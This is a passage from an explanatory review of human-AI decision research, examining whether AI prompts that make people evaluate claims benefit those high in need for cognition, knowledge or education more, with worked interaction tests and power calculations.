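The conclusion rests mostly on the first row, where the group high in need for cognition gained significantly (d = .57, p = .002) and the low group did not (d = .15). In the second row, both groups gained significantly and by similar amounts (d = .69 and .57). In the third row, over-reliance fell significantly only in the high group, by 20 points compared with 13 in the low group. But the high group started higher, and over-reliance fell by about a quarter in both groups.

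The first two rows together suggest that the groups may have diverged after spotting the AI's mistake. With forcing, they were about equally good at noticing that the AI had picked the wrong ingredient. Once they had found the right one, the high group chose the best replacement about 38 per cent of the time (11 out of 29) and the low group about 23 per cent (6 out of 26). The AI's advice didn't help with this step because it concerned a different ingredient. Forcing may therefore have made both groups question the AI, but the low group then had more trouble choosing a replacement. That would be a difference in knowledge or skill more than in willingness to think, although the numbers are small enough that chance could explain it.

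The measure of need for cognition also has a weakness, because participants answered its four questions halfway through the experiment, after using one of the designs. Someone who had just struggled with a dozen meals might be less likely to say they enjoy hard problems.

### Testing whether the groups differ

A significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another do not show that the two effects differ. If a prompt raises accuracy by 10 points among older people (p = .04) and by 9 points among younger people (p = .06), only the first result is significant, but the prompt has worked almost equally well for both. To find out whether the groups differ, researchers have to test the difference between the two gains with an interaction test.

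Buçinca and colleagues do not report such a test, but their figures allow a rough one for getting both steps right:

1. The high group gained 9 percentage points and the low group gained 3, so the difference between the gains is 6 points.
2. Each of the four averages has a *standard error* of about 2 points, which is the typical size of its chance error.
3. The standard error of the difference combines all four: √(2² + 2² + 2² + 2²) = 4 points.
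4. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives z = 6 / 4 = 1.5.

The difference has a z of 1.5 (p of about .13), below the conventional significance threshold of 1.96, so chance could easily produce a difference this large. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −2 to +14 points, so forcing may have helped the high group much more or the low group slightly more.

This calculation uses rounded figures and does not account for some people having used two of the designs it compares. Working backwards from the paper's significance tests avoids the second problem and gives almost the same answer, a z of about 1.4. The low group's result with forcing is 6 per cent in one of the paper's tables and 7 per cent in another. The higher figure would make the difference between the groups even smaller.

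The other two outcomes show hardly any sign of a difference. The same method gives a z of about 0.5 for finding the right ingredient and about 0.7 for over-reliance.

The groups differed more clearly in whether they would want to use the system frequently, which participants rated on a five-point scale. With forcing, the average rating fell from 3.75 to 3.44 in the high group and rose from 3.73 to 3.86 in the low group. The rough test gives a z between 1.7 and 2.0, depending on the method, so even this difference is borderline. It is still surprising, because one might expect people who enjoy thinking to mind forcing less. Perhaps they would have thought about the meals anyway and found the extra steps pointless. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people low in need for cognition might accept stricter forcing and benefit more from it.

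### Why an interaction needs a much larger sample

An experiment large enough to show that a prompt works is usually far too small to show whom it helps most. Suppose *N* people take part, half of whom get the prompt, and their scores have a standard deviation of σ. The average of *n* people's scores has a standard error of σ/√*n*.

The main effect is the difference between two averages, each from *N*/2 people. Its standard error is:

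√(2σ²/*N* + 2σ²/*N*) = 2σ/√*N*

For the interaction, the researchers also divide people into high and low groups of equal size. They now need four averages, each from only *N*/4 people, so the standard error is:

√(4σ²/*N* + 4σ²/*N* + 4σ²/*N* + 4σ²/*N*) = 4σ/√*N*

The interaction therefore has twice the standard error of the main effect, and it is often smaller. If people high in need for cognition gain 10 points and people low in it gain 6, the average gain is 8 points but the difference is only 4. The interaction is then half the size of the main effect with twice the standard error, so its z-score is a quarter as large. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, researchers need 4² = 16 times as many people to detect the interaction as reliably as the main effect.

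For the food experiment, this would mean about 3,200 people instead of 199. Even an interaction as large as the main effect would require four times the sample, or about 800 people. Researchers can recruit fewer people if they use each person's exact score instead of splitting people at the median, because a split treats someone just above the middle the same as the highest scorer. If scores follow a bell curve, they then need 10 times the original sample instead of 16.

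A non-significant interaction in a small experiment is therefore weak evidence that everyone gains equally. A significant one also needs caution, because only unusually large estimates reach significance in a small experiment, and these tend to exaggerate the true difference.

### Later tests of who benefits

Other researchers have treated this tentative result as established. For example, *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) states that need for cognition influences whether cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance. But in the food experiment, over-reliance fell by about the same proportion in both groups.

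That paper also looked at a related trait, actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to weigh new evidence against one's existing beliefs. The researchers tested explanations that contrast the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made. Among people who received these explanations, those high in open-minded thinking averaged 0.52 and those low in it averaged 0.42 (p = .01). The researchers describe this as a greater benefit, but the comparison includes only people who received the explanations, so part of the gap might have existed without them.

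*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct later test. In August 2026, 704 adults in the United Kingdom practised fraction problems, most of them with an AI assistant, and then took a test without it. The assistant gave only guidance unless people explicitly asked for an answer. After each practice problem, some participants read feedback on how they had used the assistant, what this meant for their practice, and what to notice about their thinking on later problems. Some earned fewer points for a correct answer if they had asked for more help, and others had both the feedback and this scoring.

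Feedback reduced the share of problems on which people asked for the complete answer by about 5 percentage points, and it raised scores on the final test by about the same amount. The improvement in scores was only just significant (p = .030), and only because the researchers had planned a one-sided test, which checks for improvement but not for harm. People who received only feedback solved 67 per cent of the test problems, compared with 65 per cent for people who had practised without AI, so feedback was not clearly better than ordinary practice.

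People high in need for cognition generally did better. Each extra point on the five-point scale was associated with about half the odds of asking for a complete answer and nearly twice the odds of solving a test problem alone. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) But Maier and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the effect of feedback depended on need for cognition.

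The estimates for the two outcomes point in opposite directions. Feedback multiplied the odds of solving a test problem by about 1.5 overall. This benefit changed by an estimated factor of 0.80 with each extra point of need for cognition, so feedback may help people who enjoy thinking slightly less. However, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.47 to 1.36, so they could also benefit more (p = .404). Feedback may have had a stronger effect on requests for complete answers among people high in need for cognition, but this estimate is even less precise (a factor of 0.65, with an interval from 0.26 to 1.62). The reward scheme, which did not reliably help on average, also seemed to work better for people high in need for cognition, but the differences were not significant (p = .148 for requests and p = .137 for the test).

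Maier and colleagues correctly report no evidence of a widening gap, but their experiment was too small to rule one out. It had 558 participants with access to AI, and detecting an interaction half the size of the main effect would take more than 5,000. The feedback also concerned how people used AI to practise fractions. It did not prompt them to evaluate claims, and the researchers had designed the assistant to give correct answers.

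Experiments with AI explanations give mixed results. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people decided on eight loan applications with different kinds of AI help. People high and low in need for cognition did not differ significantly in accuracy or mental load. Cau and Spano suggest that the trait may matter less as tasks become more complex.

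Two experiments bear on the question. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) gave people explanations about nutrition without a recommendation, and people high in need for cognition learned more. This supports the prediction that people who enjoy thinking gain more, and the design resembles an evaluation prompt because users had to draw the conclusion themselves. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested whether need for cognition changed the effect of explanations in a maze task and found no evidence that it did. The hard mazes may have led most people to rely on the AI regardless of how much they enjoy thinking. The comparison of forcing prompts by Ghosh and colleagues does not resolve the disagreement, because its interaction test combined need for cognition with other traits.

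### Who follows a mistaken AI

Other studies have examined who defers to AI. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In three experiments and a small online replication, 1,372 people answered seven trick questions of the kind used to measure cognitive reflection. Most participants could consult GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer on some questions and the tempting wrong one on others.

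In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without AI answered 46 per cent of the questions correctly. Those with access to AI answered 71 per cent correctly when it was right and 32 per cent when it was wrong. They consulted it on about half the questions, and when it gave a wrong answer, they followed it 80 per cent of the time. Some may have checked the answer and missed the mistake, rather than accepting it without scrutiny.

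Participants with higher need for cognition answered more accurately when the AI was wrong (p = .002) and consulted it less often (p = .019). But need for cognition did not reliably predict whether those who consulted the AI followed its answer (p = .410). In the second experiment, with 485 people, need for cognition did not reliably predict either consulting the AI (p = .101) or following it (p = .161).

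Shaw and Nave also report that, in their second experiment, people who consulted the AI at least twice scored lower on need for cognition than everyone else, averaging 3.36 compared with 3.57, with a p-value below one in a billion. But this test had about 2,400 degrees of freedom, which means it treated the answers to separate questions almost as if they came from separate people. There were only 485 participants, so the evidence is far weaker than the p-value suggests.

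The combined experiments show more clearly that accuracy depended less on the AI among people with a higher need for cognition, though the difference was modest. The odds of a correct answer were about 16 times as high when the AI was right as when it was wrong. For people one standard deviation above average in need for cognition, the ratio was about 17 per cent lower (p = .032), or roughly 13, so their accuracy still depended heavily on whether the AI was right.

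Another combined analysis covers only the questions on which people consulted the AI and got a wrong answer. People one standard deviation higher in need for cognition had roughly half the odds of following the AI rather than rejecting its answer and finding the correct one (p < .001). This is the strongest sign that people who enjoy thinking resist bad advice after seeing it. But rejecting the AI's answer counted as a success only if the person also solved the trick question, so the result partly reflects skill.

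*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an AI that argued for wrong answers to questions in physics, logic and probability. The AI's success in persuading people was 3.9 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of need for cognition. After correction for testing ten traits, this result narrowly missed significance (p = .054), but a related result for changes in confidence remained significant (p = .009). The researchers suggest that people low in need for cognition may have been less willing to work through the AI's long, fluent arguments.

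The link between need for cognition and using AI at all is less consistent. Moșoi, Maican and colleagues (2025), in *Do students need to think hard?*, gave 487 students economic problems and let them choose their tools. According to the abstract, students with high need for cognition relied less on AI, but the correlation was almost zero (r = .02). Students who used AI tended to solve slightly more problems, and this relationship did not depend on need for cognition (p = .966). It did depend on cognitive reflection, which was less strongly linked to success among students who used AI more (p < .001). Because students chose whether to use AI, these results don't show whom it helped.

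Disagreeing with a mistaken AI is not always a sign of careful thought. In the food experiment, when participants saw the advice immediately, those with a high need for cognition chose the AI's wrong ingredient 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for those with a low need. But the low group was no better at finding the right ingredient, because it more often chose a different wrong one (38 per cent, compared with 16).

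People who usually follow a mistaken AI have the most room to improve, but they may also be the least willing to answer a prompt seriously, so they would not necessarily gain the most from one. Shaw and Nave's third experiment came close to testing this. They paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each question whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42 per cent of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent in the control group. The researchers also measured need for cognition but do not report whether the payments and feedback helped people who scored low on it more or less than people who scored high.

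## Prior knowledge, education and media literacy

People who enjoy thinking still need relevant knowledge to evaluate a claim. For example, a hospital might announce, "Since we introduced our screening test, the share of patients who survive this cancer for five years has risen from 60 to 80 per cent. Screening saves lives." An AI assistant that prompts people to evaluate information might ask, "Could the test have changed when doctors diagnose the disease?"

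Doctors count survival from the date of diagnosis, so screening can raise the survival rate even if it saves nobody. If a patient dies of cancer at 70 after doctors found it at 67 because of symptoms, the patient survived for three years. If screening had found it at 63, the patient would have survived for seven years and counted as a five-year survivor, but still died at 70.

A novice who doesn't know how doctors count survival may answer the assistant's question by saying that the test finds the cancer earlier, and take this as a reason to believe the claim. The question doesn't help a cancer researcher either, because she sees the problem before the assistant mentions it.

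### Too little knowledge and too much

*Althea* (2026), a paper about a fact-checking assistant, points out that checking a claim takes knowledge of its subject as well as a method. An assistant can tell novices to look up what they don't know, but this may not solve the problem. According to earlier research cited in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people with lower digital literacy are especially likely to get unreliable results when they check something with a web search.

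Experts have a different problem, which educational psychologists call the *expertise reversal effect*. Guidance that helps beginners can become useless or harmful as they learn more, because they have to reconcile it with the method they already use. The cancer researcher may have been about to check whether fewer people now die of the disease, which is a better test of the hospital's claim. A series of questions about diagnosis would only delay that check.

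If many people know too little to answer a probing question, and many others would have thought of it themselves, the question will mostly help people in the middle. A study that only compares a high-knowledge group with a low-knowledge group could miss this pattern, because each group would include some people from the middle and the two might gain equally.

### An assistant that criticises the user's own argument

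*Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (Tian, Amin and Yin, 2026) compared how an AI assistant that prompts evaluation affected people with different knowledge and education. The 402 American participants each read descriptions of 20 houses, which covered eight features such as living area, kitchen quality and age. They predicted whether each house had sold for less than $100,000, $100,000 to $200,000, or more than $200,000. They also selected the features that supported their prediction and rated their confidence in it.

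The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups:

- *No AI* (104 people).
- *Recommendations* (97 people): participants saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and the features that mattered most to it.
- *Evidence* (97 people): participants saw evidence for and against each price band, but no prediction.
- *Critiques* (104 people): the AI discussed the participant's own argument, also without revealing its prediction.

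In the three groups with AI, participants judged five houses alone, then ten with the AI, then another five alone.

Suppose a participant in the critiques group predicts a price above $200,000 because of the living area and the kitchen. The AI, a simple statistical model trained on past house sales, calculates how likely this price band is given only those two features. It averages over likely values of the other six. If the result is 60 per cent, the AI then looks for three kinds of fault:

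- **Gaps.** It adds each feature the participant left out. If the probability falls to 45 per cent once the AI includes the age of the house, the change is 0.45 − 0.60 = −0.15, so the participant has overlooked evidence against the prediction.
- **Unreliable evidence.** It removes each feature the participant selected. If the probability rises to 66 per cent without the kitchen, the kitchen actually counts against the prediction.
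- **Conflicts.** It finds the features that make the strongest case for a different price band. It raises this case if they make that band more than one-third likely, which is the chance of guessing correctly among three bands.

For the first two faults, the AI ignores changes of four percentage points or less. When it finds a gap, it displays a question about how the participant's confidence would change if they considered the house's age. It shows its own estimate and the corresponding figure from past sales only after the participant answers. The participant can then revise the prediction.

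#### Fewer shared mistakes, but no gain in accuracy

The table compares critiques with recommendations for the ten houses that people judged with the AI.

| Outcome | Recommendations | Critiques | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong (over-reliance) | 67% | 54% | .035 |
| Gave a different answer when the AI was right (under-reliance) | 20% | 28% | .019 |
| Switched to the AI's answer after first disagreeing | 41% | 24% | .005 |
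| Mental demand, from 1 to 5 | 3.33 | 3.89 | .002 |

People who received critiques made fewer of the AI's mistakes but also missed more of its correct answers. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from any other group's. Recommendations and evidence both raised accuracy compared with no AI, but these gains were no longer reliable when Tian and colleagues gave the three price bands equal weight. About 63 per cent of houses in the data were in the middle band, so people could do fairly well by choosing it every time.

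Critiques may even have made people slightly less accurate than recommendations did. The AI was right about eight of the ten houses. With critiques, people on average gave its correct answer for about 0.6 fewer of those eight, and avoided its wrong answer for about 0.25 more of the other two. People who avoided the AI's mistake could still be wrong, because there were three price bands. If both groups were equally good at choosing the right band after avoiding the mistake, accuracy was about 4 to 6 percentage points lower with critiques. At these rates, critiques would lead to more correct answers than recommendations only if the AI were wrong about at least 38 per cent of the houses.

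The term "over-reliance" is also misleading for the critiques group. These participants never saw the AI's prediction, so the 54 per cent is how often they gave the same wrong answer as the AI. People working alone must sometimes give the same wrong answer too, but Tian and colleagues report reliance only for the groups with AI. It is therefore unclear whether the critiques helped people notice mistakes or people just benefited from not seeing a bad recommendation.

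The groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved from the first five houses to the last five (p = .312), so there was no sign that critiques taught people to judge houses better on their own. The researchers suspect that tiredness may have hidden some learning. Each test also had only five houses, so a single answer changed a person's score by 20 percentage points, which makes small gains hard to detect.

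Of the 102 users who gave a usable answer, 75 said they would prefer direct recommendations to critiques without a prediction, 22 preferred the critiques and five had no preference. They had used only the critiques, so they were judging direct recommendations without having tried them. One complained that the assistant "gave too much info and that confused me". Another gave a reason an expert might give for not needing AI help: "Not really helpful as I just bought a home 2 years ago."

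### Who made fewer of the AI's mistakes

Tian and colleagues repeated the comparison for people with different backgrounds. The table compares how often people gave the AI's wrong answer with critiques and with recommendations. A negative *d* means critiques reduced this over-reliance.

| Participants | Number in all four groups | Effect on over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat familiar with property markets | 207 | *d* = −0.77 (p = .001) |
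| Less familiar with property markets | 195 | Not significant |
| Very familiar with AI | 93 | *d* = −1.35 (p < .001) |
| Less familiar with AI | 309 | Not significant |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 240 | *d* = −0.66 (p = .002) |
| No bachelor's degree | About 160 | Not significant |

The researchers also measured need for cognition and cognitive reflection, but the paper does not report whether either changed the effect of the critiques. It does report that no two of the five characteristics were strongly correlated, so need for cognition is unlikely to explain the result for education.

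As with the food-replacement experiment, the paper reports no interaction test, but its figures are enough for a rough one. The overall effect was about −0.37, which should be close to the average of the effects in the two halves of the sample. If the effect was −0.77 among people familiar with property markets, it must have been near zero among the rest. The difference is then about 0.85 standard deviations, with a standard error of about 0.29, which gives a z of about 3. The same method gives a z of about 3.4 for familiarity with AI and 2.6 for education.

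All three exceed the usual threshold of 1.96, which is stronger evidence of a difference between groups than the food experiment provided for need for cognition. But Tian and colleagues examined five characteristics and about 25 outcomes, so some striking differences would appear by chance. The groups were also small. Only about 22 people in each AI condition were very familiar with AI, so the large effect for them is probably an overestimate.

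Familiarity was also self-reported, so someone who follows house prices closely and someone who only thinks they do could have given the same answer. Of the 207 people in the "familiar" group, 112 described themselves as only somewhat familiar with property markets, and just 18 as extremely familiar. The experiment therefore can't show whether experts find critiques redundant, though it supports the idea that novices struggle to use them.

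Tian and colleagues report a gain in accuracy only for people very familiar with AI, and part of that gain closed a gap with other participants. Without help, these people judged the houses less accurately than the others (p = .008). With recommendations, they again did worse than the others when the three price bands were weighted equally, perhaps because they followed the AI's mistakes. With critiques, they did significantly better on this measure than similar people without AI (*d* = 0.82, p = .037).

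#### Why education might matter

Tian and colleagues suggest that people with more education or knowledge of the task were less easily overloaded and better able to interpret the assistant's feedback, which asked them to consider how hypothetical changes to their evidence would alter a probability. Someone could understand that an old house may be worth less but still struggle with a message saying that including its age lowers the AI's confidence by 15 percentage points. If that happened, the problem was partly how the assistant presented its criticism, and clearer wording might help people without a degree.

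Among people without a degree, those who received critiques also rated the assistant as less trustworthy than those who received recommendations did (3.18 vs. 3.73 out of 5, p = .034). They rated it lower than graduates who received critiques did on every question about the assistant. In everyday life, people without a degree might stop using such an assistant before it could help them.

The researchers propose a lighter version for novices that would point out only the most serious fault and let users skip some steps. They also suggest replacing the experiment's fixed messages with explanations that a language model adapts to each user's expertise. The trial tested neither idea. Adapting the explanations would require a good measure of expertise, and a few factual questions would probably be more reliable than asking users how much they know.

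### Familiarity with AI and trust in it

People very familiar with AI repeated more of its mistakes when they received recommendations, although *The Decision to Verify* cites earlier research in which people with expertise in AI were more aware of its limitations. The findings may differ because Tian and colleagues measured familiarity instead of expertise. People who use AI every day may know little about how it fails and may come to trust it because it usually works. Tian and colleagues also suspect that these participants trusted AI more from the start.

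*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a survey of 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 examples of using generative AI at work. People reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in their own ability to do the task. The survey relies on self-reports and cannot show what caused the difference, but it suggests that knowledge of a subject and familiarity with AI could have opposite effects on people's willingness to question an answer.

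Critiques seem to help people who know the housing market, perhaps because they know enough to act on a criticism. Critiques also seem to help people who trust AI too readily, perhaps mainly because the assistant gives no verdict to follow.

### Predicting good judgement or changing a tool's effect

People with more media literacy may be better at judging claims and still gain no more from an assistant than anyone else. A characteristic is a *moderator* only if it changes the size or direction of the assistant's effect. A simple model separates the two:

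score = *b*₀ + *b*₁*T* + *b*₂*M* + *b*₃(*T* × *M*)

*T* is 1 for people who use the assistant and 0 for everyone else. *M* is 1 for people with high media literacy and 0 for those with low media literacy. The coefficient *b*₂ is how much higher the high-literacy group scores than the low-literacy group when neither uses the assistant, and *b*₃ is how much more, or less, the high-literacy group gains from using it. The table gives three imaginary results, with scores out of 100.

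| Who gains more | Low media literacy, alone → with AI | High media literacy, alone → with AI | *b*₂ | *b*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 50 → 60 | 70 → 80 | 20 | 0 |
| People with low media literacy | 50 → 60 | 70 → 72 | 20 | −8 |
| People with high media literacy | 50 → 60 | 70 → 85 | 20 | +5 |

Media literacy predicts good judgement equally well in all three cases, but who benefits most from the assistant differs from case to case.

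Researchers often report that traits such as prior knowledge predict people's scores without reporting whether those traits change a tool's effect. In *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025), people learned about AI from interactive simulations or other material, and those who knew more beforehand also scored higher afterwards (p < .001). This does not show that they learned more, because the analysis did not test whether the effect of the lesson type depended on earlier knowledge. In the three-country chatbot trial, cognitive reflection and age predicted discernment regardless of which treatment people received. Jaidka and colleagues adjusted their estimates for both traits but did not report whether either changed the chatbot's effect.

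Surveys have another limitation. Even if people with high media literacy are better at spotting false news, both may result from more education or from better critical thinking, as Droog, Vermeulen and colleagues (2025), in *Combatting the Misinformation Crisis*, point out. The same problem affects a survey of 580 Chinese university students by Tian and Zhang, in *Learners' AI Dependence and Critical Thinking*. Students who depended more on AI tended to score lower on critical thinking, but this link was weaker among those with better information literacy. Information literacy may protect students who rely on AI, or students with better information literacy may simply use it for different things. (They also reported more fatigue when they relied on AI heavily.)

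*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) reports a proper moderator test, although the moderator was AI literacy rather than media literacy. The researchers studied an online platform's assistant that could tag topics, summarise posts and check facts. They tested whether people's scores on an objective measure of AI literacy changed ten relationships, and only one result remained significant after correction for multiple tests: people with higher AI literacy were more likely to notice when the assistant had more functions. This result concerns how people see an assistant and doesn't show whether the assistant helps them judge a claim.

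No experiment appears to have measured people's media literacy beforehand and tested whether it changes how much they gain from an AI assistant that prompts them to evaluate information. The closest evidence comes from media-literacy lessons that do not use AI.

### Who gains from media-literacy lessons

Guess and colleagues (2020) tested a short list of tips for spotting false news, based on a Facebook campaign, in the United States and India. In a representative American sample, people who read the tips rated both false and mainstream headlines as less accurate, but the drop was larger for false ones, so the gap between the two ratings widened by 26.5 per cent. The gap widened by 17.5 per cent in a highly educated online sample in India. The tips had no detectable effect in a largely rural area of northern India, where far fewer people used social media. Several weeks later, the improvement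 was still measurable in the American sample but not in the Indian online sample.

These results would make sense if the tips mainly helped people who already knew how online news works. Advice to check a web address, for example, is of little use to someone who rarely sees one. But the two Indian samples differed in much more than education, including where people lived and how often they used social media, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

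More teaching does not necessarily make people better at identifying misinformation. Badrinathan (2021) gave people in India an hour of in-person training, which Jaidka and colleagues describe as among the most intensive lessons researchers have tested. The experiment included 1,224 people, and on average the training did not measurably improve their ability to identify misinformation. Supporters of the ruling party became worse at recognising false stories that favoured their side. What people want to believe can therefore matter as much as what they know, which a study of education alone would miss.

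Average effects are more encouraging in the wider research. Droog and colleagues reviewed 80 media-literacy experiments published by the end of 2022 and found that most of the lessons improved people's ability to detect misinformation. Effects on attitudes were less consistent.

The review has much less information on who benefited. Droog and colleagues recorded whether each lesson worked overall but did not compare its effects on different people, and 45 per cent of the studies did not report participants' education. Most studies were probably also too small to show whether some people benefited more than others. The typical study had 517 participants and three conditions, or about 170 people per condition. This may be enough to detect a moderate average effect, but detecting a difference in effect between groups of people usually requires a much larger sample.

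Some researchers test whether an intervention's effect differs between people, but not always its effect on how well they evaluate information. Gross and Balaban (2025), in *The Effectiveness of an Educational Intervention on Countering Disinformation*, studied 127 people aged 18 to 23, some of whom attended a 15-minute lesson on how disinformation spreads through social media. A week later, the lesson had raised participants' ratings of their own social media literacy and reduced their general belief in conspiracies. Intellectual humility (recognising the limits of one's knowledge) changed the lesson's effect on awareness of algorithms, but people who know that an algorithm selects their news can still misjudge that news.

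Lessons in *lateral reading* may depend less on prior knowledge. They teach people to leave a page and find out what other sources say about it, instead of judging it by its contents. Jaidka and colleagues cite evidence that this teaching improves people's evaluation of sources, although gains from media-literacy lessons tend to fade without reinforcement. A novice who reads about the hospital's screening test could look up what independent cancer specialists say about survival rates, but would still need enough digital literacy to recognise a reliable source.

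After asking whether the test changed the date of diagnosis, an AI assistant could also supply the missing fact, that doctors count survival from that date, and leave the reader to work out what follows. This resembles the combination of questions and advice that worked best in the experiment by Park and colleagues. To find out whom it helps, researchers could first test people's knowledge and media literacy, then randomly assign them to get the question alone, the question with the fact, or neither. If novices mainly lack knowledge, the fact should help them far more than it helps experts. If it makes little difference to novices, they probably have trouble drawing the inference.

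## Whether the benefits go mainly to people who already reason well

An assistant can improve people's judgment of information on average and still leave some of them further behind the rest. Public-health researchers call this *intervention-generated inequality*, a term Lorenc, Petticrew and colleagues use in *What types of interventions generate inequalities?* for measures that disproportionately benefit less disadvantaged groups. For example, a free running app could improve a town's average fitness but widen the gap if most of its users were already fit.

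The risk seems greatest when a measure relies on people's own efforts. *Will Cardiovascular Disease Prevention Widen Health Inequalities?* calls such measures "agentic" and argues that they generally favour people with more material or psychological resources. Advice to eat less salt is agentic because people have to read it, remember it and cook differently, whereas putting less salt in bread requires nothing of shoppers. An assistant that prompts people to evaluate a claim is more like the advice.

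The concern about these assistants can be stated as an argument:

1. They demand effort, because the user has to do part of the evaluation.
2. People differ in how able and willing they are to make this effort, and those who already reason well tend to be more able and more willing.
3. Outside experiments and classrooms, people mostly use such assistants only if they choose to.
4. People who reason well will therefore use them more and gain more from them, so the gap will widen.

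The conclusion makes two separate predictions, one about use and one about gains. Either could be true without the other.

### Three ways a gap can widen

Suppose a weaker group judges 50 per cent of claims correctly and a stronger group judges 70 per cent correctly, a gap of 20 points. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The effect of a new assistant on the gap depends on who chooses to use it, which users engage with it seriously, and how much people gain when they do. If people who don't engage gain nothing, each group's average gain is:

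share who use it × share of users who engage × gain from engaging

| What happens | Weaker group | Stronger group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 50.0 | 70.0 | 20.0 |
| Everyone engages and gains 6 points | 56.0 | 76.0 | 20.0 |
| Unequal choice: 20% and 50% use it, and all users gain 6 | 51.2 | 73.0 | 21.8 |
| Unequal engagement: everyone opens it, but only 50% and 100% engage and gain 6 | 53.0 | 76.0 | 23.0 |
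| Unequal gains: everyone engages, but the groups gain 4 and 8 | 54.0 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| Unequal choice and gains: 20% and 50% use it, and users gain 4 and 8 | 50.8 | 74.0 | 23.2 |
| Ceiling effect: everyone engages, and the groups gain 12 and 4 | 62.0 | 74.0 | 12.0 |
| Unequal choice and a ceiling: 20% and 50% use it, and users gain 12 and 4 | 52.4 | 72.0 | 19.6 |

The gap alone is a poor guide to whether a tool is worth having. With gains of 4 and 8 points, the gap is slightly wider when everyone uses the assistant (24 points) than when few people do (23.2), but both groups also do better on average, the weaker one by 3.2 points.

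The ceiling effect arises because the stronger group has less left to learn. Suppose the assistant teaches people to find out where a photograph came from, and 12 per cent of the claims depend on this check. Without help, the weaker group misjudges all of these claims and the stronger group misjudges a third of them. If everyone masters the check, the weaker group gains 12 points and the stronger group only 4, which narrows the gap by 8 points. Unequal use then cancels nearly all of that reduction. A ceiling can also appear because the test is too easy for the stronger group to show what it has learned.

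In health research, unequal uptake of a tool has not always led to unequal benefits. *Inequalities in Exclusively Mobile Interventions Targeting Weight‐Related Behaviors* reviewed 88 studies of mobile tools for diet and exercise. People of higher socioeconomic position were mostly more likely to take up the tools, but there was no similar difference in engagement or effectiveness. However, *Inequalities in the uptake of, adherence to and effectiveness of behavioural weight management interventions* cites British research suggesting that people in deprived groups may be more likely to use weight-management services.

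### Who uses an optional tutor

The largest study of voluntary use concerns mathematics. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report a two-year trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the online learning organisation Khan Academy that asks guiding questions and withholds answers. The trial took place in 18 Tennessee middle schools, during daily remedial sessions for students below grade level. The researchers randomly assigned some grades in each school to practise on Khan Academy with Khanmigo available, while the others continued their usual remedial lessons, often with other practice software.

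Almost all students tried the tutor, but few used it regularly. Among 563 students with detailed records from the second year, 96 per cent sent it at least one message. The median student wrote to it on 33 per cent of the days they practised, and in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. The most frequent tenth of users wrote to it on at least 71 per cent of their practice days, and the least frequent tenth on 9 per cent or fewer.

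Only 14.5 per cent of the students' messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The largest share, 39.4 per cent, were bare answers to the tutor's questions. Oreopoulos and Low note that these may show little effort, but are also what one would expect from students cooperating with a Socratic tutor. Another 24.2 per cent were clicks on suggested prompts, and the rest were mostly replies such as "idk", requests for the answer, or jokes and small talk.

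The programme raised mathematics scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per school year. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, emphasises the estimate of 0.14 for students who took part for a full year. The AI tutor itself may have contributed very little, because both estimates cover the whole programme and, as Oreopoulos and Low point out, practice on Khan Academy without AI produces similar gains.

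The trial confirms that many people will not use a questioning tutor just because it is available, but it doesn't show whether stronger students used it more. Oreopoulos and Low do not break down use of the tutor by earlier attainment, and the trial included only students who were already behind. They tested whether the programme's effect on scores depended on students' starting scores. Each additional standard deviation in the starting score changed the effect by an estimated 0.013 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.08. That margin is larger than the programme's average effect, so the gap between these students could have widened or narrowed.

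Oreopoulos and Low also cite earlier studies that support the concern more directly. These found that when schools merely make learning platforms available, most of the use comes from the students who need help least, and that advantaged families are more likely to claim optional educational resources. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that Khanmigo is ready for a "keen, engaged student", but that most students don't use it that way.

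But people who are struggling also have a reason to seek help. In *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026), cybersecurity students who had at least two conversations with an AI tutor during a module got almost the same grades as those who had one or none (p = .832). The tutor might not have helped, or it might have helped weaker students catch up. Because students chose how much to use it, we can't tell which from their grades.

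Need for cognition, or how much someone enjoys thinking, does not consistently predict how often people use AI advice either. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) let people click to see an AI's advice about which exercises would suit a fictional character. People high in need for cognition opened the advice 52 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for people low in it. But in Shaw and Nave's first experiment with trick questions, people higher in need for cognition consulted the AI less often. People who enjoy thinking may open advice because it gives them more to think about, or avoid it because they want to solve the problem themselves.

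### Whether the effort puts people off

Effort would deter weaker reasoners most if they also found it most unpleasant. A trial from November 2026 gives some reason to doubt that they do. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, recruited 400 American adults who could not write an equation for a simple fencing problem and turned away the 470 who could.

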